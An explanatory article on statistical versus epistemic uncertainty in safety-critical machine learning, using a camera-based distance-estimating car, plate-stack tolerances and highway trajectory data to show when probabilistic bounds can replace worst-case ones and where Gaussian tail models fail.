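# Statistical and epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical machine learning, and what Gaussian error models leave out

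## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and why does safety engineering separate them?

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people. Engineers who build such systems commonly sort what they cannot predict exactly into two kinds of uncertainty. *Statistical* uncertainty, which many authors call *aleatoric* (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice), comes from random variation, and a probability distribution can describe it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing how a system or its surroundings behave, and learning more could in principle reduce it. A similar distinction existed before machine learning. Functional safety, the discipline concerned with malfunctions in electrical and electronic equipment, traditionally separates random hardware errors from systematic errors in hardware and software. *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023), a slide deck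 from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, adds noisy environmental sensors and an unpredictable environment to these two sources.

### A car that judges distance from a camera

One example is a car that brakes based on its estimated distance to whatever is ahead. A neural network trained on a large collection of road scenes makes each estimate from a single camera image.

Camera noise makes two pictures of the same parked van, taken a tenth of a second apart, differ slightly in their pixels, so the network puts the van at 29.6 metres in one and 30.3 in the other. This scatter is statistical uncertainty, and more training pictures would not remove it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives sensor noise and motion noise as examples, and points out that the amount of noise can depend on the image. A richly textured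 scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident depth estimate, while a featureless wall should allow only a very uncertain one.

Now suppose that the training scenes contain thousands of cars and no refrigerators. If a refrigerator falls off a lorry, the network's output depends on what it learned from cars, and we have little basis for predicting it. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training on pictures of refrigerators on roads would reduce it. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) reports a similar case, in which objects were pasted into street scenes and fed to MonoDepth, a network trained on the KITTI driving dataset. The network's depth map showed a car as an obstacle, but showed a refrigerator and a dog, both absent from the training set, as flat road. Adding a shadow underneath made the network detect both, though it detected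 the refrigerator only up to the edge between its two doors. The network seems to locate an object by the point where it touches the ground, and to need a strong edge there, which the shadow under a car nearly always supplies. The experiment covered one network and one dataset, so it illustrates a kind of failure but doesn't establish how often current systems fail this way.

The reliance on ground contact opens another way to fail. For a camera at height $Y$ above a flat road, with focal length $f$ in pixels, an object that touches the road $y$ pixels below the image centre lies at distance

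$$Z = \frac{f\,Y}{y}.$$

The formula holds only for a level camera, and a network that has learned something like it depends on the camera pointing where it pointed in training. When van Dijk and de Croon imitated tilts of two to three degrees by cropping the images higher or lower, only about 71% of the shift in the horizon appeared in MonoDepth's output, and the estimated distances to obstacles changed with the tilt. Suppose the bracket that holds the car's camera sags by a little under one degree, and the people who calculated the car's risk listed noise and rare obstacles but not sagging brackets. If $f$ = 700 pixels and $Y$ = 1.5 metres, a van 30 metres away touches the road 35 pixels below the centre of the image. The sag moves that point up by 10 pixels. If the network corrects for 71% of the shift, it in effect places the point 32.1 pixels below the centre and estimates the distance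 at 32.7 metres.

The sagging bracket is an *unmodelled cause*, meaning something that can produce failure but is missing from the model behind the risk figure. Some authors call this ontological uncertainty. Once someone lists the bracket as a possible cause, it becomes an ordinary gap in knowledge that tests can fill.

### Turning a bound into a probability

For the noise, an engineer would like a distribution, and the usual first choice is the *Gaussian error model*, which assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. An error of $e$ metres then has the density

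$$p(e) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(e-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean error and $\sigma^2$ the variance. These two numbers fix the probability of every error size (for several errors at once, a matrix of covariances replaces the variance). By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random effects, none of which dominates, comes close to a normal distribution almost regardless of how each effect behaves by itself. An error that adds up many small disturbances in lens, sensor and electronics is therefore a natural candidate for the bell curve. The habit runs deep: Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, note that classical statistics often assumes a normally distributed error that does not depend on the input, and that the method of least squares follows from this. Kendall and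 Gal also use a Gaussian for the noise in their depth network, which outputs a variance for each pixel alongside the distance.

Suppose $\mu$ is zero and $\sigma$ is half a metre. About two thirds of the estimates fall within half a metre of the truth, and an overestimate of more than 1.5 metres occurs roughly once in 740 frames. Errors of that size lie in the *tail*, the part of a distribution that holds its rare, extreme values. Most of the danger comes from these errors, since a car can easily allow for half a metre.

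A cautious engineer designs the brakes under a *worst-case assumption*. The engineer picks the most harmful error in a stated set, such as a distance estimate three metres too long, and makes sure the car still stops in time, regardless of how likely that error is. The extra stopping distance is a *safety margin*, capacity held in reserve beyond the expected error. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which studies software that blocks a controller's unsafe actions and uses a car and a pedestrian as its case, finds that worst-case guarantees make controllers overly conservative. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), strict bounds on safety-relevant quantities are also generally intractable or impractical, and a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\epsilon$ may be easier to establish.

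Moving from one sort of guarantee to the other is what *relaxing a worst-case assumption* means. A bound that must always hold gives way to one that may fail with a small stated probability, the *violation probability* $\delta$:

$$P(e > 3\ \text{metres}) \le \delta.$$

Three metres is six standard deviations here, and the Gaussian density puts $\delta$ at about one in a billion.

The reliability of that number depends on the conditions under which it was calculated. One condition is *independence*, which means that one error carries no information about another. If the errors in successive frames are independent, averaging a hundred frames cuts the scatter from fifty centimetres to five. The sagging bracket shifts every frame by 2.7 metres in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce that error. Another thirty centimetres of ordinary noise is then enough to break the three-metre bound,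 which now happens in more than one frame in four.

Another condition is that people use the car in the same conditions in which developers collected its data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the two, such as when a system trained on summer pictures is used on winter roads. Such a shift can disrupt *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about one in a hundred of the frames to which it assigns a 1% chance of a one-metre overestimate should have that error. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that good calibration is achievable in the laboratory and that the real difficulty is distribution shift. The manufacturer eventually puts $\delta$ and its conditions into an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the car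 is safe enough for a given use.

### Safety as less risk and less ignorance

Decision theorists make a similar distinction. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains that a decision is "under risk" when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or too imprecise. Roulette is the standard example of risk, while choosing between two dinner parties is an example of uncertainty. Uncertainty also includes situations where the outcomes themselves are unknown, so it covers the case of the bracket. Hansson thinks that pure risk hardly exists outside textbooks. An engineer may have a good failure rate for a component and still doubt that it applies in a new design. Human behavior is even harder to quantify. Drivers with better brakes have gone faster or braked later, and no one can meaningfully estimate how much of the improvement they will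 offset before anyone has driven the new car.

The two kinds of uncertainty also have different remedies. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a warning detector that produces false alarms. Even with a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, whether an alarm goes off on a given day is random, and the main way to reduce the effect is to switch to a more reliable detector or an independent one. If the rate itself is in doubt, research before the decision may be worthwhile. For the car, the first remedy is buying a better sensor and the second is photographing refrigerators. According to the same appendix, further study can also increase uncertainty by revealing sources that nobody had recognised.

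Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, reviewed 24 principles from the safety literature and concluded that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, applied the underlying definition of safety to learned systems, as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. They count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its severity for people passes some threshold, which a misfiled e-mail does not. Risk is the expected severity when the distribution of outcomes is known. There is epistemic uncertainty when that distribution is unknown or only partly known. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had described the two aims as reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected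 harms."

If two cars have the same estimated accident rate but only one has been tested with odd objects on the road, that car is safer by Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition. A purely probabilistic definition can miss this difference. Varshney and Alemzadeh also apply to machine learning the four strategies into which Möller and Hansson group their principles: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

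### Why a low average error is not enough

Machine learning has a risk of its own to minimise. Let $X$ be an image, $Y$ the true distance, $h$ the function that the network computes and $L$ a loss, such as the squared difference between estimate and truth. The *expected risk* is the average loss over the true distribution $f_{X,Y}$ of images and distances:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)] = \int\!\!\int L(h(x),y)\,f_{X,Y}(x,y)\,dy\,dx.$$

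Nobody has access to $f_{X,Y}$. Developers have $m$ training examples, and they choose $h$ to make the *empirical risk* small, which is the average loss on those examples:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Under standard assumptions, the empirical risk approaches the expected risk as the number of training samples $m$ grows. Varshney and Alemzadeh credit empirical risk minimization with much of machine learning's success, but give three reasons why it falls short for safety.

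The training examples may come from a different distribution than the data the system will process in use. It may also be impossible to find out which distribution the examples came from, in which case the standard statistical corrections for this shift cannot be used.

Even examples from the right distribution can leave large regions empty, because situations there are improbable. In such a region the output of $h$ depends entirely on *inductive bias*, meaning the preferences built into the family of functions from which training selects. Errors there barely change the average error. If a refrigerator appears in one frame out of a million and the estimate for that frame is twenty metres off, this adds only 0.0004 square metres to the mean squared error, while ordinary noise contributes 0.25.

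Lastly, the theory relies on laws of large numbers, but a deployed system makes a finite number of predictions. Over a short run, the realised loss can be far above the expected risk, even for the best possible $h$. Varshney's example is a diagnostic model for a handful of patients, where the largest error matters more than the average one. This reason doesn't quite fit under epistemic uncertainty, because a bad run of draws from a known distribution is chance, which probability theory describes well. It also matters less for a fleet that processes billions of frames, while the other two reasons apply just as strongly there.

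Varshney and Alemzadeh also criticise the loss function. Squared error penalises a distance estimate equally for being two metres too short or two metres too long, though the first error may cause a needless jolt and the second could kill a pedestrian. A fatal crash in May 2016 showed how little can be learned from an average. According to Kendall and Gal, an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Varshney and Alemzadeh say the crash was the first known fatality in over 130 million miles with the system, and attribute it to a very rare combination of the truck's height, its colour against the sky and the positions of the vehicles.

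### One word with two meanings

The word "statistical" can confuse readers who come from physics. Duarte and colleagues warn that particle physicists usually picture an experiment of fixed design collecting more and more data, so that its statistical uncertainty shrinks while its "systematic" uncertainty stays. In machine learning, statistical (or aleatoric) uncertainty is the part said not to shrink, while further information reduces epistemic uncertainty, which some authors call systematic.

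Duarte and colleagues see no paradox in this, and the parked van example shows why. When $n$ independent frames are averaged, the noise in the average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Physicists call this noise the statistical error. Machine-learning researchers use "statistical uncertainty" to mean the scatter of the next single frame, which is still half a metre. This scatter matters to a car that has to brake now, because it has few frames to average.

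The word "model" can mislead in the same way. To a physicist it tends to mean a theory of the particles and the detector, and to a machine-learning researcher it tends to mean the trained function. Epistemic uncertainty in machine learning is therefore often just uncertainty about the network's parameters, which *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) estimates on the assumption that the architecture is correct. Uncertainty about the parameters does not cover physical faults such as a loose bracket. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) states its criticism in its title, and *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) shows that rival schools disagree about what the methods should measure.

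### The claim in dispute

One possible rule is that engineers can safely replace a worst-case assumption with a probabilistic one only when the uncertainty behind it is statistical. For the car, they could then accept a violation probability for sensor noise but not for refrigerators or brackets. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) similarly argues that independence may be a fair assumption for sensing errors but not for predictions of what people will do, and that current models of human behaviour cannot support guarantees at a $\delta$ below $10^{-8}$. The rule is too permissive if the distributions engineers fit to random noise also fail to describe it, and too strict if someone can put a defensible probability on a gap in knowledge.

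Some people call epistemic uncertainty "unquantifiable", but others dispute the word. Hansson describes hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk from uncertainty, but acknowledge that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability. The National Academies hold that Bayesian probability, which can treat a probability as a degree of belief, can address both kinds of uncertainty.

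## When can a worst-case bound safely be replaced by a probabilistic one?

Relaxing a worst-case assumption helps most when many separate errors add up, because independent errors rarely all have the same sign. Suppose a stack of 100 metal plates has to fit into a housing. Each plate may be up to 0.01 mm too thick or too thin, and the designer has to decide how much spare room to leave above the stack's nominal height. In units of 0.01 mm, the error $X_i$ of plate $i$ lies between −1 and 1, and the spare room has to cover the sum $S = X_1 + \dots + X_{100}$.

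### A hundred small errors

If every plate is as thick as its tolerance allows, the sum is 100, so a full millimetre of room is enough for any plates within tolerance. Because this calculation uses only the tolerance, it holds however often thick plates occur and whether or not they occur together. It would still fail for a plate outside the tolerance, such as one with a burr on it.

Now suppose that the errors are independent and uniform, meaning that every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Each error then has a mean of zero and a variance of

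$$\int_{-1}^{1} \frac{x^2}{2}\,dx = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The variances of independent errors add, so the sum has variance 100/3 and a standard deviation of 5.77. By the central limit theorem, its distribution is close to normal, and six standard deviations again correspond to a violation probability of one in a billion. A designer who accepts that probability can leave 6.0 × 5.77 ≈ 34.6 units of room, about a third of the worst case.

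Besides independence, this step assumes that the normal curve is accurate far out in the tail. The central limit theorem establishes that the curve is a good approximation overall, which is weak support for a probability of $10^{-9}$. The Berry–Esseen bound on the approximation's error is several hundredths for 100 uniform errors, tens of millions of times the probability in question. The approximation happens to err on the safe side for uniform errors, where a more exact calculation puts the chance of passing 34.6 at about half of one in a billion, but it can underestimate the risk for other kinds of error.

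Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, does without the normal curve. For any positive number $\lambda$, the sum $S$ reaches $t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda S}$ reaches $e^{\lambda t}$. A quantity that is never negative and has mean $m$ reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $m/c$ (Markov's inequality), so

$$P(S \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S}\big] = e^{-\lambda t}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_i}\big].$$

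Independence is what allows the mean of the product to split into a product of means. Between −1 and 1 the exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its two end points. For an error with mean zero it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_i}\big] \le \frac{e^{\lambda}+e^{-\lambda}}{2} \le e^{\lambda^2/2}.$$

The whole bound is therefore at most $\exp(-\lambda t + n\lambda^2/2)$. It is smallest at $\lambda = t/n$, which gives

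$$P(S \ge t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2n}\right).$$

With $n$ = 100, the right-hand side equals one in a billion at $t = \sqrt{200 \ln 10^9} \approx 64.4$.

Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the errors are independent, have a mean of zero and stay within ±1. The extra 30 units make the allowance safe whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose the machine that makes the plates always misses by the full tolerance, so that each plate is one unit too thick or one unit too thin, with equal probability. The errors still meet all three conditions, but the standard deviation of their sum is now 10. A designer who had assumed uniform errors and left 34.6 units would find that about one stack in 5,000 doesn't fit. The 64.4 units would still be enough, and little of that space would be wasted, since the sum reaches 60 about once in two billion stacks.

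Someone who knows the variance but not the shape of the distribution can get a tighter bound than Hoeffding's from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the limits and gives 44.7. The four figures show how much the bound tightens as each new assumption about the plates is added to the earlier ones.

| What the designer knows | Room needed |
|---|---|
| Each error lies between −1 and 1 | 100 |
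| The errors are independent and average zero | 64.4 |
| Each error has a variance of 1/3 | 44.7 |
| The sum follows a normal distribution | 34.6 |

How much a probabilistic bound improves on the worst case depends heavily on the number of errors, $n$. The worst case grows in proportion to $n$, while Hoeffding's bound and the Gaussian one grow with $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 plates, the worst case is 10,000, Hoeffding's bound is 644 and the Gaussian one is 346. For ten plates, Hoeffding's bound is 20.4 and the Gaussian one is 11.0, so at this violation probability neither improves on the worst case of 10. There is also no improvement in a system where one large error dominates all the others.

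### From a sum to a design

A designer usually has choices to make as well as a margin to set. Write $x$ for the choices, $u$ for the uncertain quantities and $f(x,u) \le 0$ for the requirement. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, describe two main ways to handle such a problem. Robust optimisation imposes a *robust constraint*, which must hold for every value in a stated set $U$:

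$$f(x,u) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

The alternative is a *chance constraint*, which may fail with probability $\delta$:

$$P\big(f(x,u) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For a linear requirement with Gaussian uncertainty, the chance constraint has a simple form. Suppose a food manufacturer buys $x_j$ kilograms of grain from supplier $j$, each kilogram contains $a_j$ grams of a contaminant, and the batch as a whole may contain at most $b$ grams. The requirement is $a^\top x \le b$, where the manufacturer doesn't know $a$ exactly. If $a$ is normal with mean $\bar a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the total is also normal, with mean $\bar a^\top x$ and variance $x^\top \Sigma x$. The chance constraint then becomes

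$$\bar a^\top x + z_\delta \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x} \;\le\; b,$$

that is, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation must stay within the limit. The multiplier $z_\delta$ is 2.3 for a violation probability of one in a hundred and 6.0 for one in a billion.

Splitting an order of 100 kilograms equally among a hundred independent suppliers, instead of buying it all from one, divides the standard deviation by ten, the square root of the number of suppliers. An optimisation program that looks for the cheapest acceptable mix will spread the order in this way, which makes the design depend more heavily on the suppliers being independent. A wet summer that spoils everyone's grain would undo the benefit. An independence assumption that was roughly right for the old design may therefore be much less safe for the optimised one.

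Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise between the two kinds of constraint in 2004. The designer gives each coefficient a range, $\bar a_j \pm \hat a_j$, and then sets an *uncertainty budget* $\Gamma$, which limits how many coefficients may be at their worst at once. For a whole number $\Gamma$ the constraint is

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \max_{|J| \le \Gamma}\, \sum_{j \in J} \hat a_j |x_j| \;\le\; b,$$

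where $J$ runs over all groups of at most $\Gamma$ coefficients. The maximum picks out whichever group would do the most damage to the chosen design. A budget of zero ignores the uncertainty, while a budget equal to the number of coefficients $n$ restores the full worst case. In between, the problem can still be written as a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large.

Taken literally, the budget guarantees, without any probabilities, that the batch passes if no more than $\Gamma$ suppliers deliver grain at the bad end of their range and the rest deliver exactly what was expected. If the deviations are independent and symmetric about zero, the budget also gives a probabilistic bound, and the constraint fails with probability at most $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n)$. For 100 suppliers, a violation probability of 1% needs a budget of about 30. One in a billion needs 64.4, the same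 figure as for the plates, because both come from Hoeffding's inequality. The literal reading suits a designer who has reason to believe that only a few things can go wrong together, and who would rather justify that belief than choose a distribution and justify it.

### Checking a sample of the cases

Besides requiring margins, robust constraints are often hard to compute with. A set $U$ that contains a continuous range of values imposes infinitely many constraints. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) points out that such problems are difficult even when each constraint is convex (so that a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best). The *scenario approach*, which Calafiore and Campi introduced, replaces the infinite set with a random sample. The designer draws $N$ values of the uncertain quantities independently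 from a probability distribution, enforces the constraint for those values only, and solves the resulting ordinary problem.

A design that passes on the sampled cases will probably fail on some of the others. The theory limits how many. Let $d$ be the number of design variables, $\varepsilon$ the share of cases on which the designer tolerates failure, and $\beta$ the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the result means nothing. If the problem is convex and

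$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the design violates the constraint on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases. The $\varepsilon$ plays the part of the violation probability $\delta$.

Campi and colleagues give the example of a compensator that cancels noise in a device's output. The device has four parameters whose exact values are unknown, and these depend on two underlying quantities that each lie between −1/3 and 1/3. The design variables are the compensator's two gains and the largest output variance to be allowed, so $d$ = 3. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\beta = 10^{-10}$, the formula requires 5,206 samples. A standard solver found gains that keep the variance at or below 1.16 in all of them. Apart from a one-in-ten-billion chance that the samples were unrepresentative, this means the gains keep the variance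 within that limit in at least 99% of all cases. A compensator tuned to the nominal parameters would remove the noise completely if those parameters were right, whereas the robust one would leave a variance of about 0.12. Elsewhere in the range, though, the tuned compensator leaves a variance above 1.16.

Raising confidence in the sample takes relatively few extra samples, because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering $\beta$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ raises the number of samples from 5,206 to 9,811. An early version of the bound had $\beta$ itself in the denominator and would have required three trillion samples at $\beta = 10^{-10}$. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, by Campi and Garatti, proves a sharper result, from which the current formula follows. Applying that result's exact condition directly would require only about 2,900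 samples at the same $\beta$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ requires many more samples, since a tenfold reduction in violations takes ten times as many, and at one in a billion the example would need 52 billion.

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, say that many control problems that are hard to solve robustly become tractable if robustness is understood in a "risk-adjusted sense". The risk depends on the distribution from which the designer draws the samples. According to Campi and colleagues, this distribution sometimes measures how likely each case is and sometimes only the relative importance the designer gives it. In the second case, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% means 1% of the designer's total weighting, which need not be close to the failure rate.

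The compensator's samwere drawn uniformly from the whole square of possible values, but a real device might operate mostly near its nominal values. One parameter, which governs how strongly each output carries over into the next, is close to its nominal value of 0.45 only in a patch at the centre, about 0.1% of the square, and is close to 0.95 almost everywhere else. A guarantee that the compensator fails in at most 1% of the square could therefore hold even if it failed everywhere in that patch. The figure of 0.12 at the centre suggests that it doesn't fail there, but the theorem alone would not have ruled that out.

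### What the gain rests on

Some methods require more than others, but a designer can safely replace a worst-case bound with a probabilistic one only if four conditions hold.

1. The designer knows the distribution of the errors, or can at least bound it.
2. The errors are independent, or the designer knows how they depend on one another.
3. The conditions behind the data still hold when people use the system.
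4. Breaking the bound occasionally has a tolerable cost.

The two conditions on distributions and dependence determine whether the violation probability can be calculated. *Formalizing Probabilistic Safety Claims*, by Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Narkawicz, sets out the calculation for a program that warns of conflicts between aircraft. Each aircraft broadcasts its position and velocity once a second, and the program checks whether two aircraft will breach the required separation of five nautical miles within the next few minutes. The paper treats lost broadcasts and satellite positioning errors as random hazards. It writes the probability of each outcome as a nested integral in which the distribution of one hazard may depend on the value of another, so the hazards need not be independent. However, the designer must know how the program's answer depends on the hazards and how the hazards depend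 on each other.

Herencia-Zapana and colleagues also run the program with a larger protection radius and a longer lookahead to make an all-clear more trustworthy. This padding covers small errors with a worst-case bound, so a probabilistic bound is needed only for larger errors and longer gaps between received broadcasts. They count a positioning error as a hazard only if an aircraft's position is off by at least some threshold, such as 30 metres, or its velocity by 0.3 metres per second. Below those thresholds, the relative position of two aircraft is off by less than 60 metres and their relative velocity by less than 0.6 metres per second. If the last five broadcasts were lost and the program looks three minutes ahead, the predicted separation is off by less than 60 + 0.6 × 185 = 171 metres. Adding 171 metres to the radius and five seconds to the lookahead therefore covers every error below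 the thresholds, provided both aircraft fly straight.

The thresholds come from a specification that holds 95% of the time. With two aircraft and two measurements each, at least one of the four measurements would exceed its threshold in 18.5% of cases if they were independent. A designer who knows nothing about their dependence can add the four 5% probabilities to get an upper limit of 20%, which is only slightly higher. Dependence matters much more when safety relies on a backup. Two sensors that each fail one time in twenty fail together one time in 400 if they are independent, but could fail together as often as one time in twenty if they share a cause.

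A probabilistic bound can fail when conditions change, even if the designer measured the original distribution well. Suppose the rollers that press the plates wear down, so that the errors are now uniform between −0.4 and 1. Every plate still passes inspection, but the average stack is now 30 units too tall, and about one stack in eight exceeds the 34.6 units of room. The worst-case bound of 100 units still holds. The factory could catch this drift by measuring a hundred new plates, which would give the average error to within about 0.04 units. Learned systems are harder to monitor this way because their inputs have many more dimensions than the thickness of a plate. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a research workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, says that probabilistic guarantees for such systems rely on assumptions about the input distribution that may not hold in practice,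 and that the methods are brittle when the distribution shifts.

A chance constraint limits how often a requirement fails, but not by how much. For the scenario approach, *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the largest violation alongside its probability. For the plates, leaving the size of the violation unbounded is harmless. If the normal curve is right, a stack that exceeds 34.6 units does so by slightly less than one unit on average, and a worker can swap one plate for another. But if the load on a pressure vessel exceeds its strength, there may be no chance to correct the problem.

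Overestimating the worst case can make a system too cautious and therefore less safe, a concern raised by participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI*. For example, a car that brakes hard for every conceivable measurement error is more likely to be hit from behind. The designer therefore has to compare the harm from a violated bound with the harm from a bound that is too strict.

That comparison depends on the number of occasions as well as the probability. If one stack in a billion doesn't fit, a factory that assembles a thousand stacks a year would produce one about every million years. The distance-measuring car had the same one-in-a-billion probability of a three-metre overestimate, but for each frame, and at ten frames a second it processes 36,000 frames an hour. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would make about 36 of these errors every day, even if the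 Gaussian model were exactly right.

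## Where does a Gaussian error model fail even for random error?

The probability of one in a billion for a three-metre overestimate came from a formula. Nobody had watched the car for a billion frames. If errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of errors larger than $k$ standard deviations in either direction is

$$P(|e| > k\sigma) = 2\int_k^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,dz.$$

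The right-hand side depends only on $k$, so an engineer who has estimated $\sigma$ from ordinary errors also gets probabilities for errors larger than anyone has observed. Because the exponent contains the square of $z$, the probability shrinks extremely fast as $k$ grows.

Other bell-shaped curves behave differently. *Student's t distribution* resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails, and a number called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy they are. With three degrees of freedom and a variance of one, its density is

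$$f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi\,(1+x^2)^2}.$$

Far from the centre, an error twice as large is only about eight times rarer. The table compares this distribution with a normal distribution of the same variance.

| Error larger than | Normal distribution | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 in 3.2 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 2σ | 1 in 22 | 1 in 25 |
| 3σ | 1 in 370 | 1 in 72 |
| 4σ | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 162 |
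| 5σ | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 309 |
| 6σ | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 526 |

The normal and t distributions give nearly the same probability of an error larger than two standard deviations, but their probabilities of an error larger than six differ by a factor of almost a million. If a car processes ten frames a second and $\sigma$ is half a metre, it would misjudge a distance by more than three metres about once in 14,000 hours under the normal distribution and about once a minute under the t distribution.

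A large sample would show that errors from this t distribution are not Gaussian, because 82% of them lie within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for the normal curve. A rarer disturbance can go undetected. Suppose that low sun shines into the lens in one frame out of 10,000 and widens the scatter in that frame from 0.5 to 2.5 metres. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.5 to 0.5006 metres. In a sample of 10,000 frames, the normal curve predicts 27 errors larger than 1.5 metres, and the sun adds about half an error. The fitted curve would still match most samples well. Yet overestimates of more than three metres occur about once in 87,000 frames, more than 11,000 times as often as the model predicts.

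Small mistakes in $\sigma$ also matter this far into the tail. If the true value is 55 centimetres instead of 50, a three-metre overestimate is about 25 times as likely as the model predicts, even if the errors are normally distributed.

### Human drivers on German highways

In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick tested how well such models describe the paths of real cars. At the time, planning methods that guaranteed safety around people used a violation probability $\delta$ of 0.001 or more. A car with a $\delta$ of 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving breaks its safety requirement about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimated from American accident data that the equivalent $\delta$ for human drivers is below $10^{-7}$.

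They used highD, a dataset of German highway traffic filmed by drones. They cut the recordings into ten-second trajectories and noted the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. Each model received the first two seconds of a trajectory and predicted the rest.

Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. To try to remove distribution shift, they trained the models for each test case on cases with similar traffic in which the car had stayed within two feet of the test car's path for the first two seconds. They also gave the models the driver's target lane, which a real car's software would have to predict. They counted a violation only if the car left the predicted region within two seconds, because planning software keeps updating its predictions.

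Even so, the best-fitting Gaussian was usable only down to a violation probability of about 0.01. Below that, the observed number of violations differed greatly from the expected number. Cheng and colleagues also fitted mixtures of two, three and four Gaussians, because a single bell curve may be too crude for drivers who choose between a few manoeuvres. The mixtures did no better at low $\delta$.

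The predicted region also became too large to be useful. A tube of five standard deviations around the expected path ($\delta$ of roughly $10^{-7}$) reached into the neighbouring lanes, because cars that normally keep to their lane occasionally swerve. Other cars would have had difficulty driving alongside. The Gaussian model thus had much of the drawback of a worst-case assumption and still did not give a trustworthy probability.

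*Quantile regression* fits a tube without first choosing a curve. For a $\delta$ of 0.1, it fits the smallest tube that contains 90% of the training trajectories. This worked much better than the Gaussian for $\delta$ above 0.1, but its accuracy also fell rapidly at smaller values, because placing the boundary requires some trajectories outside it, and at very small $\delta$ there are few or none.

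More data lowered the smallest $\delta$ at which the tubes were accurate, but only in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, with an $r^2$ of 0.995 for the fitted trend. If that trend continued, accuracy at $\delta = 10^{-8}$ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. The projection goes far beyond the range of the data, but simple counting supports it, since observing a one-in-a-million event takes about a million trajectories.

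Cheng and colleagues also cite a lower bound from learning theory to argue that other methods would not need less data. That bound applies to methods that must work for any distribution. A researcher who assumes a shape for the tail can extrapolate from fewer observations, but the accuracy of the result depends on that assumption.

Cheng and colleagues used artificial data to isolate the effect of the distribution's shape from everything else that could go wrong on a road. They fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 random points and tested it on ten million more from the same source. When the source was Gaussian, the fit was very good. When they added uniform noise, the model was too cautious, much as the normal approximation was for the uniform plate errors. With non-uniform noise of the same magnitude, violations at low $\delta$ were about ten times as frequent as predicted, and more training points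 didn't help. Quantile regression, trained on a million Gaussian points, was accurate down to $\delta = 0.001$ but deteriorated below that, as it had on the highway.

This failure involves only statistical uncertainty. The test cars behaved like cars in the training data, and their paths scattered at random around a prediction, but the normal curve described the tail of that scatter badly. Statistical uncertainty alone therefore does not justify relaxing a worst-case assumption. Engineers also need evidence about the tail at the probability they intend to use.

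### Heavier tails in newer data

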